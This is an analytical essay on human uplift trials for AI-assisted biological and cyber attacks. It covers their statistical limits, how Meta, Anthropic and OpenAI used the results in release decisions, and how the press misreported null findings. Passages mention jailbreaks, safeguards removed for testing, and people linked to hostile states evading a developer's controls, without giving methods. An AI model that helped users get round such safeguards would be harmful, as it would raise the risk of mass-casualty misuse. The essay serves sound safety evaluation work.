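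Most of Active Site's participants were studying for STEM degrees. This places them close to the middle group, where Righetti expects the largest increase, so testing them was reasonable. But it doesn't resolve the point about timing, because experts could still gain first, and a null result for novices doesn't set an upper limit on how much a model helps someone with years of laboratory experience.

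Measuring that is difficult. Researchers can recruit 150 beginners who are roughly alike, but experts range from recent graduates to professors with 20 years of practice. One proposed solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. Differences in ability between people then matter much less. The tasks still have to be equally hard, and what people learn from the first must not help them with the second.

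Righetti also wants trials of expert teams working on new problems, where success can't be judged against an established procedure. He expects these trials to be substantially harder to run than the Active Site trial, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and the work needs closer oversight. He argues that researchers should start piloting the trials now.

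## How developers have used null and small effects in release decisions

AI developers can't wait for trials of expert teams, or for a novice trial large enough to detect a doubling, every time they release a model, so they need a rule for deciding on weak evidence. One rule is to release a model with ordinary safeguards unless a study shows uplift. Another is to add strong safeguards unless the evidence excludes uplift, which is the logic of a non-inferiority trial. After a null result from a small study, the first rule allows release with ordinary safeguards, while the second still requires strong ones.

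In 2024, developers mostly acted as the first rule would suggest. OpenAI ran its trial of GPT-4, and Anthropic ran one of Claude 3. Anthropic's trial, which Gupta and colleagues list in their comparison of uplift studies, had 30 experts in three groups and found no significant uplift. If the groups were equal, each had ten people, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. Anthropic released Claude 3 with its baseline safeguards.

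### Meta and Llama 3

Meta's null results supported its decision to release the weights of Llama 3 for anyone to download. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two uplift studies. In one, novice and expert hackers attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. The other tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. Meta reported no significant uplift in either study. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that the model "does not appear to significantly improve" the success rate of cyberattacks over the open web.

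Everyone in the hacking study worked without the model first, so practice could have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit. A larger sample would not have fixed this, but having half the participants start with the model would have dealt with most of it. For the chemical and biological study, Meta reported its conclusion without group scores or a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how large an uplift the study ruled out.

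Meta disclosed even less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 without publishing any uplift figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covers seven developers and reports a human trial on biological weapons only for Anthropic. It lists "None" for Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. The tally evidently covers only recent models, since OpenAI and Meta had run earlier studies.

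A null result has to bear more weight when a developer releases the weights. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost society an amount *C*, and that leaving out necessary ones would cost *L*. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever

probability of dangerous uplift > *C* / *L*.

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the safeguards are justified above a probability of 5%. This ratio might apply to a company that runs the model on its own servers and could correct a mistake within six months. If nobody could recall the model, and the same mistake did harm at the same rate for five years, *L* would be ten times larger and the safeguards would be justified above 0.5%. Small trials can't reduce a reasonable person's estimate that far. After the Active Site trial, the undecided observer in the earlier Bayesian example still assigned a 5% probability to a doubling.

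The comparison is a little unfair to open models, because *C* may be larger for them too. Keeping the weights private prevents uses that a filter on a company's server would allow, such as running the model on confidential data or studying how it works. But releasing the weights can't be undone, and a developer that waits can still release them later. Users can also retrain an open model, which may raise its uplift above what Meta measured at release.

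Meta released a filter, Llama Guard 3, alongside Llama 3. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recommended that companies hosting the model use the filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. This protects against misuse of a hosted copy, but anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filter out.

### Claude Opus 4 and "unable to rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, these included tighter cybersecurity, measures against jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals) and extra systems to detect and refuse harmful requests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist, though it was not certain the model posed a severe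 risk.

Part of the evidence was a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

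| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which is below the lower limit, but Anthropic wrote that the result was close enough that it was "unable to rule out" the need for ASL-3.

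The uncertainty in the ratio supports that decision. Anthropic did not define the "±" figures in its description of the result, but the upper end of Opus 4's interval is above 2.8 under any of the usual interpretations. The table assumes nine people per group.

| If "±" means | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
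| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Sonnet 4 is the harder case. Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3, but the trial excludes an uplift of 2.8 only on the first reading. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who had found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but considered Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor.

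The result also depended on how Deloitte scored the plans. The average score showed a difference between the groups because it gave credit for partial progress. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so if the trial had counted only workable plans, all the groups could have scored zero, a null result. It is less clear how much partial progress matters when no plan would have worked, and Anthropic called trials of written plans "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

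The trial could not have reached the upper limit of 5×. As *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, five times the comparison group's score of 25% is 125%. Even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. The trial could therefore test only the lower limit, and a reader who noticed only that Opus 4 was "well below 5×" would have been reassured by a result that was guaranteed.

### Why the later ratios do not form a trend

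Anthropic ran a second series of trials with biology PhDs, who wrote a protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures the protocol contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The internet-only scores are calculated from the published ratios.

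| Model | Score with AI | Score with internet only | Ratio | Critical failures with AI | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 9.6 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 4.3 | 3 |

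From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the score with AI rose by a third, but its ratio to the internet-only score rose by only 8%. Neither increase shows how much the model improved, because people had twice as many days in the later trial and the internet-only group also improved. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier internet-only score would give a ratio of 2.4, but that would attribute the benefit of the extra time to the model.

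Readers can also go wrong by comparing ratios across the two series. Opus 4 had a ratio of 2.53 among novices planning an acquisition and 1.82 among PhD biologists writing a protocol. Someone who compared the 2.53 with Opus 4.5's 1.97, which comes from the protocol series, would conclude that uplift had fallen over six months.

The groups were small, which adds noise. Ten people used Opus 4.6, twelve used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those written with the older Opus 4.5, which could reflect the shorter time, chance, or a real weakness in the newer model. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, so this series is not a set of null results.

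Anthropic also changed its benchmark for the trial. Before testing Opus 4.5, it registered that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of increasing capability. For Mythos Preview, the benchmark was an average below 1.8. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, well short of the new benchmark, though it would have met the old one. The stricter benchmark is defensible because a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work, and Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise the benchmark. But registering a benchmark in advance gives less protection if it changes from one model to the next.

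The Opus 4.5 result also shows that Anthropic placed the burden of proof differently for ASL-4, the next level, which was meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 was just below the registered limit of 2, much closer than Opus 4 had been to 2.8. If scores varied by about 0.13 from person to person, the 95% interval would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.5. An interval that included the limit had led to more protection in May, but in November Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not merit the higher protections. The number of critical failures was still above the threshold, outside testers had found only some increase in risk, and the model already had ASL-3 safeguards.

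### Protection by default

By 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped using uplift trials to decide whether its strongest models needed safeguards against misuse by novices. In a February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that automated tests showed to be at least as capable as Opus 4. It reserved the more expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. The report's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore included the novice trial of Opus 4 from nine months earlier.

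The same month, Anthropic stopped naming its capability thresholds after safety levels. The threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known weapons became CB-1, and the one for novel weapons, which would otherwise require world-leading specialists, became CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would classify Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In September, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed the CB-1 threshold, but that the model was generally more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as passing it.

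This is a sensible way to spend money on trials, because a trial can't improve the decision if the model will get the safeguards regardless of the result. But nobody outside the company can tell from these documents whether novices gain twice or ten times as much from a 2026 model as from Opus 4, and forecasters and governments need that number even if Anthropic doesn't.

The human studies in the newer system cards are small and mostly concern CB-2. For Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with an expert in using LLMs on a harmless counterpart of the problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a plant-disease specialist, and two of the other three outscored all of them. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation,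 because it suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise.

Here, the alarming result was a *lack* of difference between groups, but six teams are too few to show that the specialists' advantage had disappeared. Teams without specialists took the top two places, which would happen one time in five if the two kinds of team were equal, and could also happen if specialists were somewhat better. All the teams had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far apart they would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

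Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 border but had not crossed it, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It still added filters on advanced biology research to the public version, Claude Fable 5. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the later model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how much the conclusion depends on a few people's opinions. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The review also criticises Anthropic for not having disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological conclusions.

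Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 does not cite the Active Site trial in its account of human testing or in its case for treating the model as CB-1. This is a little surprising, because the trial's participants had used Opus 4, the model that first led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, and Anthropic still listed hands-on laboratory skill as a major uncertainty in April 2026. Citing the trial would probably not have changed the decision. The trial could not rule out that Opus 4 and its contemporaries doubled the completion rate, so it is weak evidence that a much stronger model is safe. But citing it would have given readers the most direct evidence available on whether better plans lead to more success in the laboratory.

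### OpenAI and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. It classified ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, as having "High" capability in biology. This meant OpenAI thought the system might meaningfully help novices cause severe biological harm. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised the company for doing so "even without definitive evidence of risk". OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way when it released that model in August.

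OpenAI had treated uncertainty differently in 2024, when it summarised its GPT-4 study as showing at most a mild uplift. By 2025, a lack of proof that a model was dangerous was no longer enough to avoid extra safeguards. But OpenAI had no new public null result to reinterpret. The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial for OpenAI's current models.

Teran describes three levels of safeguards. The system blocks direct requests for help with weapons, usually gives only general answers to questions that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes, and answers basic science questions normally. OpenAI also monitors conversations over time because it expects that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions. Anthropic makes the same assumption about novices, and acknowledges that its safeguards would be less reliable if someone could get a complete plan in one session and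 carry it out without further help.

### What each kind of error costs

The Active Site trial had 36% power to detect a near-doubling of the completion rate. If a model really had that effect, a developer that adds safeguards only after a significant result in such a trial would leave them out almost two times in three.

A developer could instead remove safeguards only if the 95% confidence interval excludes a doubling, but would then often keep them on a harmless model. If the model made no difference at all, a trial of this size would meet that condition only about one time in five.

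The worse mistake is the one that could cause more damage. Anthropic argues that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of a catastrophic biological attack should be a high priority.

Precaution has drawbacks that uplift studies don't measure. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the filters stricter than ideal and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. In its apps, a blocked question goes to an older Claude model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Companies with business reasons can apply for exemptions, and one large life-sciences firm could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Such schemes help established institutions most, because a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to pass the vetting. Anthropic restricts its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, even more, offering it only to vetted organisations because of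 its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology.

Releasing a model too freely can be a harder mistake to notice, because nobody may learn until much later that the model helped an attacker. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security, particularly when they rely on a lack of tacit knowledge to stop attackers.

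The precautionary rule can also give false security if developers apply it to the wrong people. According to WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the threshold for meaningfully helping sophisticated users with dangerous research, so their safeguards were directed mostly at novices. The release decision therefore rested on a judgement that uplift was small for experts and on the precautionary rule for everyone else.

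Even after a developer decides that a model needs safeguards, they may be off for some conversations, and the decision doesn't reduce risk there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological filters for contractors.

Requiring a developer to show that a model is safe gives it a reason to pay for a large trial, but only if good evidence could change the outcome. Anthropic's phrase "compelling evidence to the contrary" doesn't specify what result would be compelling, so it is unclear whether a trial could change the outcome. With a published limit on uplift, a developer could justify lighter safeguards by showing that its model stays below the limit, and outsiders could check the claim. Few developers would run a trial large enough to rule out even a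 twofold uplift for a single model, but several could share the cost.

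## How the press and policymakers have read the results

Developers can look at the full data from their own trials before they release a model, but most other people learn about an uplift study from a headline or a single sentence. Writers who shorten the result tend to report "not statistically significant" as "no effect", a finding about one model as a finding about "AI", and a test of planning an attack, or looking up information about one, as a test of making a weapon. They also tend to leave out the date of the experiment. Some writers err in the opposite direction and treat a weak trend or a large ratio as proof of danger.

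### Changes that begin with the researchers

At least one of these changes began in a developer's own summary of its study. OpenAI designed its GPT-4 trial to measure whether the model gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet did. But OpenAI's summary described a mild uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy". Walsh thought this might overstate the result, because the participants had only answered research questions. OpenAI did add that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

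The findings of the RAND exercise changed in a similar way as others reported them. By Walsh's account, Mouton and colleagues concluded on publication that LLMs do not add to the danger of non-state actors carrying out a biological attack. They had tested only two models from summer 2023, and only on written plans. In the same report, they wrote that their results could not disprove the existence of risk. People discussing the study online simplified the finding further, claiming that LLMs have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons. That claim treats a null result as an effect of zero, and it extends a test of two models on planning to all LLMs and to making the weapons.

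The paper on the Active Site trial contains three versions of its main result, and they don't mean the same thing.

| Wording used by Hong and colleagues | What it claims | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "no significant difference" | The p-value was above the threshold | Yes |
| "did not substantially increase" completion | Any increase was small | Yes, if "substantially" means more than about 7 percentage points; no, if it means a doubling |
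| "did not improve completion" | The AI gave no benefit | Only as a description of these 153 people |

Hong and colleagues follow the last of these statements with a warning, in the same sentence, that so few people succeeded that the result is not very informative. Quoting only the first half of the sentence makes a fair statement misleading.

Researchers who expect larger effects in future can make the same mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues correctly report that the groups' success rates "did not differ significantly", but they titled their article *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a question that makes sense only if there was no uplift.

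### One GPT-4 trial, three stories

In 2024, readers could form quite different beliefs about OpenAI's trial depending on which outlet they read. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, told readers of the news site Semafor that the company had good news, "sort of". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* was more sarcastic about the company's reassurance. The AI newsletter The Batch welcomed the result in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*.

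| Source | Wording | How it differs from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anders | GPT-4 "only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon" | An upper limit becomes an estimate, and research becomes making |
| Gizmodo | "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon" | Points on a scale become a percentage increase, and research becomes making |
| *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* | "no more risky than online search" | A non-significant gain becomes no gain |

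OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" sets an upper limit, so the true uplift could be smaller, or zero. The Semafor headline gives an amount instead. In the text, Anders kept "at most" but applied it to the risk rather than to the uplift in accuracy, and a small gain in accuracy isn't necessarily a small risk. Anders didn't mention statistical significance, so readers couldn't tell that the trial had not established even a slight benefit.

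Gizmodo reported that the differences were not significant and that OpenAI had not tested whether anyone could physically build a weapon, but its percentages are wrong. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale. That is 8.8% of ten points, but most readers will take an "8.8% increase" to mean that people with GPT-4 scored 8.8% higher than those without it. This would be true only if those without it had averaged 10 out of 10, which would have left no room for improvement. If they had averaged 5, the increase would have been 17.6%.

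Gizmodo also wrote that participants had to plan a bioweapon from start to finish, but the five tasks covered different agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. The article gave the impression that everyone in the AI group had the research-only model, when the students had the standard one.

Gizmodo's article jokingly asked what a few percentage points matter when the outcome might be the end of humanity. This is the article's best point. It is the expected-harm argument, and it is a good reason not to be satisfied with the word "mild".

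The Batch reported the scores correctly and said the differences were not statistically significant, but it then concluded that GPT-4 didn't provide more information than a user could find by searching the web. The figures it reported don't support this conclusion, because experts with GPT-4 scored 0.82 points higher on completeness, and the trial did not show that this gain was due to chance.

### The Active Site trial in the news

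In April 2026, The New York Times published an investigation of chatbots and biological weapons, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The article has one sentence on an unnamed "study backed by AI companies", whose description fits the Active Site trial. The sentence says that chatbots can help novices learn certain lab skills, but that the technology "isn't particularly helpful" for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

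Both halves of the sentence are stated more firmly than the evidence supports. The clearest sign of help with lab skills was the time people took over cell culture, and the difference in pass rates fell just short of statistical significance. "Isn't particularly helpful" describes a small effect, but the trial's results don't show whether the effect on the whole sequence was small. The sentence also gives no date, numbers or model names. By April, the newest models in the trial were about eight months old, but a reader would naturally take "the technology" to mean the chatbots of 2026.

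The phrase "backed by AI companies" is fair but incomplete. Active Site thanks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, and two philanthropic organisations, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for funding. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. Walsh had pointed out in 2024 that studies paid for by AI companies would always carry a perceived conflict of interest. But researchers at independent institutions may not be able to get the unreleased or modified models that the companies have, so their studies can be less informative.

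The Economist's account the following month was much better. *Bio hazards* (2026) reported that AI models had provided "no significant uplift" in a trial of 153 people, and that four people with LLMs had completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. It also noted that newer models had appeared since the trial and that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told The Economist that the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

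The phrase "no significant uplift" can still mislead. In ordinary English, "significant" means large or important, so many readers will take the phrase to mean "no uplift worth worrying about". "No *statistically* significant uplift" is slightly clumsier but less likely to mislead. Giving the counts of four and five helps more than either phrase, because readers can then see how little data the result rests on.

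The article left out the gains on individual tasks, which The New York Times had included. It also presented a second null result less carefully than the first, with the claim that people who used chatbots heavily did no better than people who used them sparingly. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, and the result was imprecise.

The Economist also reported Luca Righetti's view that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all. More than half of the people who completed the core tasks had only the internet, so the novices' success is a reason to take novices seriously in general but isn't evidence that AI helped them.

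Nine people in the trial completed all the core tasks, but a claim has circulated online that no group did. The mistake matters because a true zero would be much more reassuring. If none of the 153 participants had succeeded, the rule of three would put the completion rate for such novices below about 2%, whereas the observed rate was about 6%.

Some people online also conclude that any uplift novices get in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. The trial supports this for mid-2025 models if "dangerous" means a gain of 10 percentage points on the core sequence, but not if it means a doubling.

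### Weak evidence presented as proof of danger

Institutions can also make their own results sound more alarming than they are. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors" in complex biological experiments, including for malicious use. The pilot compared five people with AI to five without, and the researchers had described the results only as consistent with uplift. They also thought the task was too easy to complete without AI, which makes "complex" a questionable description. Most readers will take the announcement as a finding that AI provided uplift, though "ways" could refer to the researchers' observations of how the chatbot helped people.

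A headline can also exaggerate by leaving out the comparison group. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* gives the AI group's pass rate correctly, but omits the internet-only group's rate, which was 55%, or about four-fifths as high. The article reports no significant overall improvement, but people who see only the headline will miss this.

Coverage can also overstate large effects by treating an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. According to *Novice Uplift?*, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI led its coverage of the study by Zhang and colleagues with a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. The figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy only slightly more than tripled. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was following the paper, which describes the ratio in the same way. Scale AI, whose research division published the study, was more careful about its real-world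 implications, noting that the work took place entirely on computers and that people would still have to turn any knowledge into action.

The Economist reported that novices with LLMs in that study outscored experts on a virology test, by 28% to 22%. It left out the score of novices without LLMs, about 5%. Including that score would have made the effect look larger.

Most of the New York Times investigation concerns transcripts rather than trials. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described testing a chatbot that planned an attack and answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". Other scientists shared more than a dozen conversations. The transcripts show what a chatbot will tell an expert who presses it, but they can't show uplift because nobody did the same work without the chatbot. Google replied that some of the information was already public, but a chatbot can still gather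 scattered public information into a plan, and Relman's remark suggests that it may raise ideas a person would not have searched for.

According to the same investigation, police in India arrested a physician in August 2025 on suspicion of plotting an attack, and the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered searches. The case is evidence that people planning attacks use chatbots, but it doesn't show that the suspect got further because of them.

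These distinctions are easy to lose in a retelling. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) introduced the same investigation with the line "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons". The scientists in the original story were specialists who set out to test the chatbots, but Newser's line omits them, so the chatbots seem to be teaching anybody.

Two pieces in The Economist differ in a similar way. Its news report focused on how little the models had helped novices in the laboratory. An editorial, *From cyber-security to biosecurity*, based its argument on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do by itself on hard biological problems, some of which no human tested had solved. The editorial said AI could conceivably give "a misanthropic loner the power to end humanity". The two pieces don't contradict each other, because the editorial is a forecast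 about future models and the trial measured people using older ones. But they would give readers very different ideas of the evidence.

### What the results have meant for policy

Writers have used null results to argue for opposite policies. The Batch called the GPT-4 result a "welcome antidote" to alarm about AI, and warned that unfounded fears could slow developments that would do tremendous good. The Economist took the Active Site trial as a reason for caution, arguing that developers might need to release new models more slowly because four models with better biological abilities had appeared in the six months it took to publish the result.

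The Batch's argument works only if OpenAI's trial ruled out a harmful uplift, which it did not. The Economist's argument is stronger because it holds whether the null result is reassuring or alarming. It depends only on the evidence arriving too late, as the dates show it does. This doesn't settle whether the benefits of slower releases would outweigh the drawbacks, which no uplift study measures.

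Government concern predates all of these trials. Gizmodo noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 raised the possibility that AI could "substantially lower the barrier for entry" to biological weapons. That year, the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen, and a colleague took a box of the unassembled pieces to a White House meeting on biological risks. The Star reports that the chatbot's instructions were accurate. The demonstration made the danger vivid to officials, but it had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift.

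Gizmodo and Anders suggested that OpenAI was responding to pressure from lawmakers when it published its reassuring result a few months later. Walsh urged policymakers not to treat either of the 2024 trials as definitive and to use them mainly as a guide to designing better ones. He also wanted researchers to name the models they tested, which Mouton and colleagues had not done, so that regulators could learn which kinds of model have which effects.

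In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, published a report on open-weight models. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. This is a sound way to treat an undetermined result, and the RAND and OpenAI trials are consistent with the agency's conclusion. But the trials are weak evidence about open models, because OpenAI tested a model whose weights it keeps private, and neither trial covered a model that users had retrained to remove its safeguards.

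In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence that LLMs could increase biological risk by providing information and plans, and that specialised AI tools could do so by helping to design biological materials. They found the studies immature, often speculative and limited in their methods, and concluded that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the models of the time.

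Their criticism of the studies is well founded, but it weakens their conclusion, because studies this limited can't provide much reassurance either. Someone could still defend the conclusion on other grounds, such as the many obstacles an attacker faces outside the laboratory.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment written by a large group of experts and backed by many governments, came out shortly before the Active Site paper. Hong and colleagues cite it to support their statement that researchers had done little to establish whether high benchmark scores lead to better human performance in a laboratory. Officials therefore read that edition before the largest trial on the question was public.

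By September 2026, the American debate had moved on to whether the government should review powerful models before release. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios article, reported on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. Because the question covers both present and future risk, the figure doesn't show how many experts think the risk has already risen. The survey also measures opinion, and expert opinion can be wrong. Before the Active Site trial, virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

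In the same article, Bettelheim and Owens reported carefully on another kind of evidence. Anthropic had disclosed five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The article included the company's caveat that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats "currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic took the cases to show that researchers linked to hostile states were evading its controls. Without the caveat, readers could easily have mistaken attempted use for uplift.

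There is little documented evidence that an uplift trial has changed a government decision. The clearest evidence that the Active Site result changed minds comes from a survey by Parry and colleagues, in which forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. Press coverage may have influenced the debate more broadly. Jia and colleagues credit it with reviving the argument over uplift in 2026, and they fear that biosecurity professionals have come to rely too heavily on novices' lack of experience. Hong and colleagues concluded from their own trial that policy can't rest on a single assessment of current models and has to change as researchers repeat the measurements.

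### How to report a null result

The account that METR published shows that a short summary can be accurate. It describes signs of help at individual steps and no significant effect on success across the three core tasks, and it calls the result a snapshot from mid-2025. Adding the numbers and the limits of the test gives a form of words that works for most uplift studies:

*In [year], [number and kind of people] attempted [task] with [models] or with only [the comparison]. [Result with AI], compared with [result without]. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study could not rule out [the largest effect compatible with the data]. It did not test [the next step readers might assume it covered].*

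The Batch's headline was "Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon development". The form above would turn the story into this:

*In a study published in January 2024, 50 biology experts researched questions about biological threats, half with GPT-4 and the internet and half with only the internet. Those with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a larger benefit. It did not test whether anyone could make a weapon.*

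OpenAI didn't publish a confidence interval, so a summary has to say "a larger benefit" instead of giving a number. A matching headline, no longer than the original, would be "Small study leaves open how much GPT-4 helps people research biological threats".

Newspapers often have room for only one sentence about a study, as The New York Times did for the Active Site trial. In one word fewer than it printed, the newspaper could have written, "In a 2025 trial partly funded by an AI industry group, 4 of 77 novices with chatbots completed three core laboratory tasks, against 5 of 76 with only the internet, too few to show whether the chatbots helped or hindered."
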